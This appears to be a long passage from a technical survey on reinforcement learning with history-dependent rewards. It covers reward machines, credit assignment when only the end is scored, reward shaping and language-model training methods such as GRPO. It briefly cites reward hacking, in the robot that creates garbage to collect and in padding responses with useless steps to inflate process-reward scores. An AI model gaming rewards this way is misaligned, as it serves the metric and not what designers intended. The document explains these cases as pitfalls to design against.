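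*Reward Machines* describes a simple way to avoid this waste if the designer knows the reward machine. After each real step, the learner computes what the reward and next machine state would have been from every possible machine state, and updates all the corresponding estimates. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, and it wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that this earns nothing. With the extra updates, the robot also learns how to reach the office once it has the coffee. Combined with table-based Q-learning, the method converges to an optimal policy as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

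Too much reuse can lead to a suboptimal policy. The same paper describes a faster method that learns a separate skill for each change of machine state, such as getting coffee, and then learns when to use each skill. Each skill aims to finish as soon as possible and ignores what comes next, so the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

Trapasso and colleagues separate the two factors in an algorithm called QR-Max. It builds on R-Max, an older algorithm that explores by assuming the highest possible reward wherever it lacks data. R-Max has to collect data for every combination of state, action and memory value. QR-Max collects data on the environment for every combination of state and action, and data on the memory for every combination of state and memory value. Their largest setting has 225 locations, 4 actions and 8 memory values.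 The experiments required 39 observations for each estimate of the environment, but only one for each estimate of the memory, which changes deterministically. Filling in every estimate therefore takes 225 × 4 × 8 × 39 = 280,800 observations for R-Max, and 225 × 4 × 39 + 225 × 8 = 36,900 for QR-Max.

In the experiments, an agent ran office errands on three grids, where it sometimes slipped sideways. The shortest errands were to bring coffee or mail to the office. The longest was to visit four places in order, collect coffee and mail, and then go to the office. Training stopped when a statistical test could no longer distinguish the agent's results from those of the optimal policy. The table gives the number of training steps on the largest grid, averaged over 30 runs.

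| Learner | Bring coffee | Longest errand |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 501,559 | 5,471,046 |
| Q-learning with updates for every machine state (QRM) | 297,975 | 891,160 |
| R-Max | 201,731 | 1,581,301 |
| R-Max with updates for every machine state | 73,832 | 128,950 |
| QR-Max | 98,663 | 159,597 |
| QR-Max with updates for every machine state | 33,815 | 14,717 |

The advantage of QR-Max over R-Max roughly matches the number of stages the agent has to tell apart. Across the three grids, R-Max needed 1.6 to 2.8 times as many steps as QR-Max for the two errands with two stages, 3.2 to 5.1 times as many for the two with four stages, and 7.5 to 9.9 times as many for the one with eight. We would expect this if R-Max relearns the layout of the office at every stage.

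The last row is odd because the longest errand took fewer steps than the shortest. The stopping rule may be partly responsible. Even the optimal policy completes the longest errand in only 6.55% of runs, so a test based on results is less able to distinguish a mediocre policy from the best one.

Reuse doesn't guarantee that the agent collects the experience it needs. In a maze with two coffee machines, coffee earned a reward of 1 from the nearer machine and 1,000 from the other. QR-Max learned the best policy in about 20,000 steps and R-Max in 82,000. QRM needed 9.9 million, although it knew the reward machine and reused every step. It explored only by acting at random a tenth of the time, and for most of its training it kept going to the nearer coffee machine.

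Bourel and colleagues proved that a similar reduction in regret is possible. Suppose there are O locations, A actions, Q machine states and at most E relevant labels in any machine state. The regret bound for a standard learner on the combined states is proportional to QO√A, and the bound for their algorithm is proportional to √(Q²E + O²A). With the 225 locations, 4 actions and 8 machine states above, and E = 3, their algorithm's bound is an eighth of the standard learner's. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference in regret could be smaller or larger.

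If the designer knows both the value and the rule for updating the memory, the learner only needs experience of how the environment responds to each action in each original state, however many histories there are. In the 30-day example with visible daily results, one life still provides all the experience the person needs. For a known value, the exponential number of histories increases the computation required but not the experience, though that computation can be prohibitive. With full-history states, the method of updating every memory state would make about 537 million updates after each day 30.

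All of this assumes that the remembered facts don't affect how the environment behaves. If a bad first day left the person too tired to enjoy reading, copying experience from lives with a good first day would produce false data. If the value itself is unknown and could be anything, the lower bounds in the previous section still apply.

### Finding a smaller memory in data

Usually a designer has to write the reward machine and its labels by hand. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to infer both from the behavior of an agent that already performs the task well. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different paths, its memory must distinguish those paths. The method collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find a small machine that distinguishes the paths in every pair. With S places and at most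 u machine states, a machine that does this for all paths of up to S × u² steps also does it for longer ones. For 10 places and 3 machine states, that is 90 steps. The guarantee assumes that we know how the agent would act after every path of that length. This is demanding because the number of paths can grow exponentially with their length.

Data may also fail to show that any memory is necessary. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives an example with two models of a maze and two actions, "wait" and "run". In one model, running reveals a cue that appeared at the start, while in the other it gives a random result. Waiting gives a random result in both. If the agent always waits, the data fit both models equally well, even though the agent has been in every memory state of the first model. Someone who starts out thinking the models equally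 likely will therefore still think so after any amount of this data.

The three-day life has the same problem. If the last day is bad in every recorded life, nobody receives the bonus, and the value always equals the number of good days. Even if the records contain many good and bad first days, they can't show that the first day affects how much a good last day is worth. Two lives with good last days and different first days would show it. Murjani and Patel give a fast algorithm that checks whether a given way of collecting data can distinguish two candidate models. The algorithm can also identify an experiment that would distinguish them. Earlier guarantees for learning from recorded data assume that the data are informative enough, and this assumption failed in three of Murjani and Patel's four test environments.

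Another approach is to learn the memory and the policy together. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a fixed number of memory states. One neural network picks the next memory state from the old one, the last action and the new observation. Another picks an action from the memory state. Both networks choose at random, with probabilities that training adjusts, so memory updates can be trained in the same way as actions. For each step of a run, the algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onwards by the direction of change in the networks' parameters that would make the step's memory update and action more likely. The sum of these products is, on average, the gradient of the expected reward. Kar and colleagues proved this for observations and rewards that depend on the entire history. What the agent learns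 about how to continue after one history then applies to every other history that leads to the same memory state.

In five environments, with ten training runs in each, this method had a higher median score than two versions of an older method that trains the memory to predict future observations. The scores came from the best checkpoint of each run, which favors methods with erratic results. Most of the tasks also test a different kind of memory from the one a non-additive value needs. In one, the agent balances a pole while observing only velocities, so it must remember the past to work out the current state.

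Training is guaranteed to approach a policy that small changes no longer improve, but this may not be the best policy. The gradient estimates are also noisy. The usual remedy is to learn a value function alongside the policy, but here that function would have to cover every possible history, and Kar and colleagues note that nobody knows how to estimate it efficiently.

### Similarity that comes from the learner

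A function approximator can transfer experience between histories even if their branches never rejoin. It calculates each estimate from features of the history, so one experience changes the estimates for many histories. The assumption about which histories are similar comes from the features or the design of the network, not from the augmented problem, and it can be wrong.

Suppose a learner estimates the value of a 30-day life as a constant plus a separate weight for each good day. The learner can find the weights from a few dozen varied lives. But if all lives are equally likely, the best such formula is wrong by exactly ¼ for every life. It adds 1.5 for a good last day, but that day is worth 2 after a bad first day and 1 after a good one.

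This leads to bad decisions. Suppose the person can have either a good day 29 for certain or an 80% chance of a good day 30. The formula values the first option at 1 and the second at 1.2, so the learner always picks the second. After a good first day, that is a mistake because the second option is worth only 0.8. Adding the product term from the previous section makes the formula exact.

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested how well a neural network transfers experience between different values of stock, the running total of past rewards. Their agent, DηN, takes its current situation and stock as input and estimates the probability distribution of the future return for each action. In the first tests, its goal was to bring the sum of the stock and the future return as close to zero as possible, so with a starting stock of −7 it had to aim for a return of 7.

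In a 4 × 4 grid, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1. The researchers found it essential to vary the starting stock at random during training. Each of 30 training runs produced a single network that handled all the requests. When asked for returns of 7, 3 and −8, the networks averaged 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87. In another grid, where the only reward was 2 and the discount factor was ½, the agent could obtain a return of 0.25 by waiting until discounting had reduced the reward to that amount.

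Other tests exposed weaknesses. In a test of risk aversion, the agent generally chose the safe option when its objective covered only the worst outcomes, and the risky one more often as the objective approached the plain average. But it sometimes ended with nothing, which was never optimal. Errors in its estimates could make it choose a starting stock from which all actions looked equally good, so it moved at random. Dividing a negative stock by the discount factor at every step also made the stock more negative, until no future reward could offset it.

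In another test, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a set minimum. With a minimum of −6, the best policy was to accept some penalties and finish in three steps. The agent usually avoided the penalties and took 4.93 steps on average. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that small errors in the estimated returns caused this, because the objective multiplied any shortfall by 50. When they raised the multiplier to 500, the average rose to 6.50 steps, as that explanation predicts.

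They also trained the agent to achieve chosen scores in the video game Pong, with 12 training runs. Requests between −4 and 2 produced average returns within 0.25 of the target, but a request for 4 produced only 2.26. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few games with returns near 4. Such a large lead may also be hard to achieve in these games, which lasted only 25 seconds. They had shortened the games because discounting reduces the effect of later points. A point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by only about 0.32, and one scored after a minute by about 0.07.

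The Pong results depended on a technique called stock editing. After recording part of a game, the researchers replaced its starting stock with a random one and recalculated all the later stocks. The edited data is valid because the stock does not affect how the ball moves. This is the same idea as updating every state of a reward machine, applied to a memory variable that can take any value. The researchers could not reproduce their results without stock editing, so in this case the network's tendency to treat similar stocks alike was not enough, and the agent also needed data that explicitly applied each experience to other stocks.

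### Models that read the whole history

Sequence models are neural networks that take a series of inputs, either updating an internal memory after each one (recurrent models) or processing the whole series at once. These models, which include language models, normally use full-history states. Kar and colleagues give the example of a user who answers "yes", which a chatbot can interpret only from what came before. Long conversations rarely repeat word for word, so a table of past conversations would be almost useless. The model can respond sensibly to a new conversation only because its training has led it to treat some different texts similarly.

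Receiving the whole history doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it. Wang and Li tested this with two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They replaced each observation with either the sum of all states so far or the change since the previous state. Either way, the agent can recover the true state from its past observations, so the best achievable result stays the same. Recovering it from sums takes only the last two observations, while recovering it from changes takes all of them. They repeated the replacement up to five times, which made the dependence on the past more complex.

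One experiment compared a learner that uses only the current observation with one that has a recurrent memory. The recurrent learner did better when the dependence on the past was complex, but both generally earned less reward as that complexity increased. Each condition had only three training runs, with default settings, so better tuning might reduce the decline. The experiment also changed what the agent observes, not what it values, and a reward that depends on the past could be easier or harder to learn.

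A reward model that reads a complete response or conversation and gives it one score is a learned value function over trajectories. It can represent interactions between distant parts of the text, because its score doesn't have to be a sum over steps. Its scores for unfamiliar histories still depend on which other histories it treats as similar to them.

A model trained on histories of one length may not score longer ones correctly. Suppose a model learns to score 30-day lives from examples. The rules "add 1 if the last day is better than the first" and "add 1 if day 30 is better than day 1" fit every example equally well, however many there are, but they disagree on a quarter of random 60-day lives. Unless someone adds examples of other lengths, the model's design and training method determine which rule it follows on the longer lives.

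## How is credit assigned when only the end is scored?

A terminal reward arrives after the last step, but the learner has to use it to improve its choices at every step. Credit assignment means working out which steps of a trajectory were responsible for its result. State augmentation makes the reward Markov, but the whole score still arrives at the end.

### From the last step back to the first

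In Monte Carlo learning, the learner waits for the final score and then moves its estimate for every state in the run towards that score. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, it moves its estimate for each state towards its estimate for the next state, plus any reward received on the way. If all the reward comes at the end, only the last state's estimate moves towards an actual score. The rest move towards other estimates, so the score's effect reaches back one more state with each run.

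Suppose every run passes through the same 30 states and ends with a score of 1. All estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. With Monte Carlo learning, all 30 estimates reach 0.9 after 22 runs. With TD learning, the first state's estimate is only 0.00000002 after 100 runs and takes about 370 runs to reach 0.9.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of TD updates can grow exponentially with the delay. In the 30-state example, the growth depends on the size of the updates. If the learner weights all past targets equally, the estimate for the first state takes trillions of runs to reach even one half. But the number of runs grows only in proportion to the delay if each update moves an estimate a fixed tenth of the distance to its target.

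Full-history states make the delay worse because a score moves back a step only when a history recurs, and long histories rarely recur. Monte Carlo learning is less affected because each run also updates the estimates for short histories, which recur often.

Monte Carlo learning's weakness is its high variance. In the 30-day version of the three-day life, a good day 15 adds exactly 1 to the total, but luck on the other days moves the total up or down by about 2.7. The learner needs about 120 runs before the standard error of its estimate for day 15 falls to half the true effect. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the length of the life. TD learning avoids most of this noise because it moves each estimate towards an average of what follows instead of the outcome of a single run, but this helps only once the later estimates are accurate.

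### Credit in the three-day life

A natural measure of a step's credit is the change it makes to the expected final value. Take the life 011, which has a value of 3. The expected value before each day depends on how the remaining days will go, and so on the policy:

| | Before day 1 | After day 1 (bad) | After day 2 (good) | After day 3 (good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value if each day is a fair coin flip | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
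| Credit | | −0.25 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Expected value if the last day is certain to be good | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit | | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

With fair coin flips, a bad first day is worth 0.5 less than an average day, but it raises the chance of the bonus from ¼ to ½, so its credit is −0.25. If the last day is certain to be good, a bad first day raises the chance of the bonus from ½ to 1, which cancels the loss and makes its credit 0. The good last day also gets no credit, because the expected value already included it.

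The same three days therefore receive different credits under different policies, although the life and its value don't change. These credits measure changes in expectation, which may not be what a day was worth to the person living it. A credit also depends on what the day is compared with. If the last day of 011 had been bad, the life would have been worth 1 instead of 3, so compared with a bad day, the last day receives a credit of 2 under either policy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, recommends that researchers state the alternative action, the policy for later steps and the scoring method with each credit they report.

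Records of past behavior can fail to show even whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an abstract example similar to this one. An agent crosses a river by bridge or tunnel, following a signal that the record omits, and always arrives. Either the bridge is always open and the tunnel is open only when the signal points to it, or the tunnel is always open and the bridge depends on the signal. Always taking the bridge would succeed more often than always taking the tunnel in the first case and less often in the second, but the record is the same in both. An experimenter who can restore the exact situation and try the other action can find out which case is true.

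In practice, learners often mix the Monte Carlo and TD approaches. Generalized advantage estimation starts with the change in expected value at the current step and adds the later changes with weights λ, λ², λ³ and so on. (A discount factor would shrink them further.) For the life 011 with fair coin flips, it gives:

| λ | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the immediate change) | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
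| ½ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (final value minus the expected value before that day) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |

With λ = 1, the bad first day receives a credit of 1.25 because the rest of the life happened to go well. Averaged over all lives with a bad first day, its credit is −0.25. If the estimated values are exact, λ affects only the noise in the credit, not its average. If they are wrong, a low λ puts more of their error into the credit the learner receives.

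### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers can also add rewards at earlier steps to speed up learning, but this is risky. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage creates more garbage to collect.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R for a move from s to s′ with

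R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this change never alters which policies are optimal, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

For a finite horizon, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the discounted sum of the added rewards is γᴴΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the final potential is always 0, only −Φ(first state) remains, which the agent's choices don't affect. The added rewards therefore change every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the guarantee holds.

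Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards around any loop of states must sum to zero, or the agent could keep collecting them by repeating the loop. For example, it could drop garbage and pick it up again.

Full-history states contain no loops, so every added reward passes this test, including the one for garbage. The designer could define the potential of a history as the number of pieces collected so far, so that each reward is a change in potential. But this potential is higher at the end of some runs than others, so the added rewards still favor a robot that creates garbage. On full histories, the protection comes entirely from requiring the final potential to be the same for every run, which means that a designer who rewards each piece has to subtract those rewards at the end.

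Setting the potential Φ(h) to the expected value of acting optimally after history h would solve the credit assignment problem. In the earlier example with two plans, a person can expect 1.5 from the patient plan and 1 from the indulgent one after a bad first day. The potential before the choice is 1.5, so the patient plan immediately earns 0 and the indulgent plan −0.5. After a good first day, the patient plan is worth 1.75 and the indulgent plan 2, so they earn −0.25 and 0. In both cases, the person can choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. But the designer has to know the values 1.5 and 2, and finding them requires the same backward calculation that solves the whole problem.

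Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with a shaping potential makes the same updates as a learner without one whose initial value estimates already include the potential. A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function. If each state is a full history, a complete table of guesses would need an entry for every history.

A rough guess can still help if it follows from a simple formula. If the potential is the number of good days so far (reset to 0 at the end), the person earns 1 for each good day as it happens, and only the bonus remains delayed. The designer needs to recognize a good day but doesn't need to know how to cause one.

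### Return decomposition

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed learning the early rewards from data. Their method, RUDDER, trains a recurrent neural network to predict a run's final score from each partial run. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end covers any remaining error. The rewards in each run then add up to its original score, so the optimal policies stay the same.

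The paper's main theoretical result shows how best to divide the final score among the steps. For a fixed policy, the expected future reward is zero after every step if and only if each step's expected reward equals the change in the expected final score, given the states and actions so far. When this holds, a learner can judge an action by averaging its immediate rewards.

The same reasoning applies to full histories. The earlier change-in-score recipe allows any score v(h) for an unfinished history. If the expected total of further rewards after history h is zero, then v(h) must equal the expected final value given h. For the three-day life with fair coin flips, this gives credits of −0.25, +0.5 and +1 after a starting credit of 1.75.

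This division stops being the best one when the policy changes. Suppose the person learns to make the last day good every time. After a bad first day, the old score is 1.5 but the expected value is now 2.5, so an average reward of 1 is still to come. The old rewards still lead to the same optimal policy, but some of the reward is delayed again. RUDDER therefore keeps revising its rewards as the agent learns.

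State augmentation can keep such predictors from giving credit to individual good days. If the final state includes a count of those days, the network can predict the score from the count alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They avoid it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states, so that each good day appears as an increase in the count.

The RUDDER paper reports tests on three artificial tasks and 52 Atari games. In one artificial task, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The correct pair lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 immediately. RUDDER learned this task faster than TD learning and several forms of reward shaping, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. On the Atari games, it learned faster than a standard method on 32 and slower on 20, and had higher final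 scores on 29 and lower ones on 23. These results suggest a modest advantage overall, with the largest gains in games with long delays. According to the paper, the extra network takes time to train, performs poorly on very long runs and can produce misleading rewards.

Later methods changed how the predictions are made. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) replaces the recurrent network with a model that aligns a run with a few demonstrations. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tests which parts of the state an action controls and credits only the decisions that control them. In a watch-repair task where one early decision determined the return 50 steps later, this method needed an average of 1,532 runs across 20 random seeds, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The task suits the method because the task's state has only a few components.

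Selvakumar also adapted the idea to a language model that completes tasks in simulated apps. In this setting, the method can't test what each action controls, so it gives extra credit to tool calls that change something. The success rate rose from 0.354 to 0.458. This evidence is weaker because each method was trained only once. The rates match 17 and 22 successes out of 48, so the difference may come from as few as five tasks.

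### One score for a whole response

A language model normally uses full-history states and writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models on a single score at the end, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, gives every token in a response the same credit. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each token's credit is its response's score minus the group's average. If the three-day life 011 belonged to a group with an average of 1.75, each day would get 1.25, including the bad first day. Training therefore reinforces every token that led to a correct answer, even those in a mistake that the model later corrected.

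Spreading credit evenly works because the errors average out over many responses. Wrong turns appear more often in failures than in successes, so they get less credit on average. The theorems on outcome labels discussed earlier also imply that a final score can be nearly as informative as step-by-step scores, at least for additive values with good coverage. But the noise grows with length. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition problems, while agents in one software engineering setup averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang judges that even credit works reasonably well for single responses and much less well for agents that take many turns.

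An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the value of each partial response, and uses those estimates in generalized advantage estimation. The estimates are hard to learn for long texts. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, instead has the model write several continuations from a partial response and uses their average score as the value estimate. VinePPO did better than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, but it takes a lot of compute. With eight continuations at every token, a response of 10,000 tokens would need 80,000 extra continuations.

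Developers can also train a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. Adding up its scores changes the objective, because these scores don't cancel along the trajectory as shaping rewards do. Suppose three steps have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the last step contains an error. The total is 2.0, but adding three harmless, useless steps with scores of 0.9 would raise it to 4.7. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum, which makes the objective non-additive. In this example, the lowest score is 0.2 with or without the added steps.

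### Step scores that helped

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same score, because each score then equals the average. This happens often when tasks are very easy or very hard. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, all attempts in a group of eight have the same outcome 66% of the time. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *My FAULT* that 59–64% of training groups in a set of text-based household tasks had this problem.

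Their method, FAULT, can learn from such groups. After each attempt, the language model reviews what it did and lists its errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quote for each. The method discards errors whose quotes don't match the record. It then estimates how strongly each type of error predicts failure within groups of attempts at the same task, and penalizes the steps where the errors occurred. The total penalty for an attempt is always smaller than the difference between success and failure.

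These penalties aren't potential-based, so they can change which successful attempt is best. For example, FAULT scores a success with fewer listed errors higher. The penalties shrink to zero by the end of training, which limits this effect.

The next table compares FAULT with GRPO and with GiGPO, which extends GRPO by also comparing the results of attempts that passed through similar situations. All three started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, already trained to diagnose errors.

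| Task | Maximum steps | GRPO | GiGPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (% successful) | 30 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| Online shopping (average score) | 15 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Questions that require web-style search (% correct) | 4 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 43.8 |

FAULT's advantage was largest on the longest tasks and disappeared on the shortest. We would expect this if the benefit comes from locating errors, because in a four-step run the final score already comes soon after any error. In a further check that supports this explanation, another language model marked the decisive error in each of 300 failed household attempts. FAULT's largest penalty fell on that step in 82 attempts, compared with 21 for GiGPO.

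The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In the shopping task, only FAULT trained on a score that gave partial credit. An earlier version of FAULT that spread the penalties over every step reached only 77.6% on the household tasks, but it also differed in other ways. The household result is therefore good evidence for the whole method, but not for step-level credit alone.

### Step scores that gave no consistent gain

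*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to operate computer programs. A separate model, also called SeekJudge, scored each trajectory as a whole and every step in it. In the standard version, the researchers added twice the average step score to the trajectory score, and GRPO gave every step the same credit. In another version, each step also received twice its own score. The table gives the change in success on test tasks, in percentage points.

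| Agent | Web browser | Presentation software | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 | +0.3 |

Wan and colleagues concluded that the added step scores gave no consistent gain. Results from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. Most of the changes in the table are small enough to be noise. The two changes of about 10 points are probably too large to be noise, but they go in opposite directions on the same kind of task.

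In one setting, though, adding the average of the step scores to the trajectory score raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%, with every step in an attempt still getting the same credit. The step scores seem to have helped the learner distinguish better attempts from worse ones, even though they didn't reliably help it identify which steps within an attempt were good.

The judge's mistakes could explain this difference. On a benchmark of deliberately difficult cases, only 44.5% of the steps that SeekJudge marked as errors were real errors, and it found only 33.1% of the real ones. Mistakes about individual steps can partly cancel in an average, but when each step receives its own score, each mistake rewards or penalizes the wrong action.

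A step's immediate quality may also be a poor measure of its credit. Opening the right menu is useful mainly because of what the agent does next, and a flawless action may contribute nothing to the task. In the version with separate scores, each step received its own score in full. If it made a later step possible, it received credit for that later step's score only through the average shared by all steps.

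FAULT succeeded even though, at the start of training, it located the main error to within two steps only 48% of the time, so judging accuracy alone doesn't explain its success. FAULT also discards claims that fail a check against the record, and it uses final outcomes to set the penalty for each type of error. SeekJudge's step scores instead follow fixed values that people chose for each type of step. The agents and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies which differences mattered. Using outcome-based penalties with SeekJudge's step labels, on the same computer tasks, would directly test the effect of those penalties.

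## What does a per-step reward mean once the state contains the past?

A step score can help an agent learn without measuring how good the step was. In ordinary usage, though, reward does measure that. Abel and colleagues note that computer science, psychology, biology and economics typically treat reward as a number for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel or the fitness benefit of a physical trait. They give three reasons for studying Markov rewards instead of rewards that depend on history:

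- Markov rewards can represent immediate worth intuitively, and people can then reason about states of affairs that combine, follow one another or recur.
- General history-based rewards may not be a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.
- Markov rewards are the standard in reinforcement learning, so knowing what they can't express helps researchers decide when to formulate a problem differently.

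A reward on full-history states is Markov in form, but it may no longer measure the immediate worth of anything.

### Evaluating an agent and guiding it

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that one reward function usually serves two purposes. It expresses the preferences by which the designer evaluates the agent, and it guides the agent's behavior through the learning algorithm. Sorg separates these purposes by having the designer evaluate the agent with one reward function and give the agent whichever reward function leads to the best results under the first.

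In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent lives on a small grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. To the designer, eating a worm is worth 0.04 and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it first carries an uneaten worm to the fish's corner. Sorg searched for the best rewards to give the agent for each length of run. The best rewards produced an agent that ate worms in runs of up to 25,000 steps, and one that learned to fish in runs of 26,000 steps or more. The designer's values for worms and fish never changed, so the agent's rewards reflected how much time it had to learn as well as how good each meal was.

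When a trajectory value U is used to evaluate the whole trajectory, the per-step rewards only have to guide the agent. Sorg calls it redundant to divide a utility into step rewards and a rule for accumulating them, because many divisions give the same utility. One reason to divide it anyway is to give the agent feedback during the trajectory.

### Four rewards for the same day

The three-day life 011 has a value of 3. The table shows four ways to assign rewards to its days, including the two sets of credits from the previous section.

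| Rule | Day 1 (bad) | Day 2 (good) | Day 3 (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's own worth, plus the bonus on day 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Change in expected value, if each day is a fair coin flip | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change in expected value, if the last day is certain to be good | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four rules rank policies identically. For any given life, the first two rules give the same total, and the other two give totals that are lower by 1.75 and 2.5, the expected values before day 1.

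The rewards for day 3 measure different things. The 3 is the worth of the whole life, and the 2 is the day's own worth plus the bonus. The 1 and the 0 measure how far the day exceeded expectations. The 1 matches the day's own quality only by coincidence, because after two good days the same rule gives a good last day a reward of 0.5. A designer could give day 3 of this life a reward of −1,000 by rewarding day 2 with 1,003 and lowering the reward for a bad last day by the same amount.

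After a bad day and a good day, a good last day earns 2 more than a bad one under every rule. On earlier days, how much more a good day earns than a bad one can depend on the rule, because later rewards can make up the difference. For example, a good first day earns 1 more than a bad one under the first rule, but the same as a bad one under the second.

### Why equal totals leave the division open

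Suppose two reward functions on full histories, r and r′, have the same total along every complete trajectory. For each history h, let Φ(h) be the sum of the r′ rewards up to h minus the sum of the r rewards up to h. Only one path leads to a full history, so Φ depends only on the state. If h⁺ is h with one more step, then

r′(h, h⁺) = r(h, h⁺) + Φ(h⁺) − Φ(h).

The two reward functions therefore differ by a potential-based shaping term. Φ is zero before the first step, because no rewards have arrived, and at the end, because the totals are equal. With discounting, Φ(h) is the difference between the discounted sums, divided by γᵗ⁻¹, and γΦ(h⁺) replaces Φ(h⁺) in the equation. Conversely, every Φ that is zero at both ends gives another reward function with the same totals.

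Because r and r′ give each trajectory the same total, every policy has the same expected return under both. A person who chooses by expected return, or who compares complete trajectories by their totals, will therefore make the same choices under either. An agent that plans or learns imperfectly might behave differently under the two, but that difference would come from the agent's limitations and wouldn't show how good each step was.

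Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved similar results for ordinary states and discounted trajectories that never end. Even if we know the exact return of every possible trajectory, we can determine the reward only up to shaping. Comparisons between whole trajectories and choices between lotteries over them don't narrow it down further.

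This ambiguity exists without state augmentation, but augmentation makes it much larger. In the 30-day life, a state that records the day number and the current day's quality leaves 58 values of Φ free, two for each day before the last. A state that records the full history leaves 1,073,741,822 free, so a shaping term can treat every life differently, whereas with the smaller state it has to treat all lives that reach the same state alike.

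### Writing and checking rewards

Suppose a reviewer checks the rewards for a 30-day life in which each day is either good or bad. If the reward depends only on the current day's quality, the reviewer can confirm that a good day earns 1 and a bad day earns 0. If it depends on the full history, a reward of 0 for a good day is neither right nor wrong by itself, because rewards on other days may make up for it. Only the total for a whole life can be right or wrong, and there are more than a billion possible lives.

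A small memory makes the rewards easier to review, because they can follow a short, simple rule. But the rule still depends on how the designer times them, such as whether the bonus comes on the last day or in advance.

Rewards defined on histories are also harder to reuse. If a good day is worth 1, we can apply that number to a life of any length, but a table of rewards for 30-day histories has no entry for a 31-day history.

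Rewards inferred from behavior can also fail in a new environment. Suppose a person chooses a plan that makes the last day good with probability ¾. A reward of 2 for a good day and 0 for a bad one averages 1.5, but so does a reward of 0 for a good day and 6 for a bad one, so we can't tell from the choice of plan which reward is right. If the probability falls to ½, the averages become 1 and 3. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old behavior can have any average wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

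### How people judge part of a trajectory

Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons between trajectory fragments of every length, including single steps and empty fragments, determine the reward for every possible step. This doesn't settle the problem, because the proof assumes that people judge a fragment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, and make random errors of a specific kind.

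Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the assumption about partial return by comparing partial return with regret, which measures how far a fragment's decisions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the aim is to reach a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but only the steps away from the goal have any regret.

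The researchers taught subjects to direct a delivery van on a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves had a small cost. The subjects then compared pairs of short paths. After excluding those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's prospects more.

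Regret also predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that regret typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with about 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The evidence against partial return is therefore fairly strong, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

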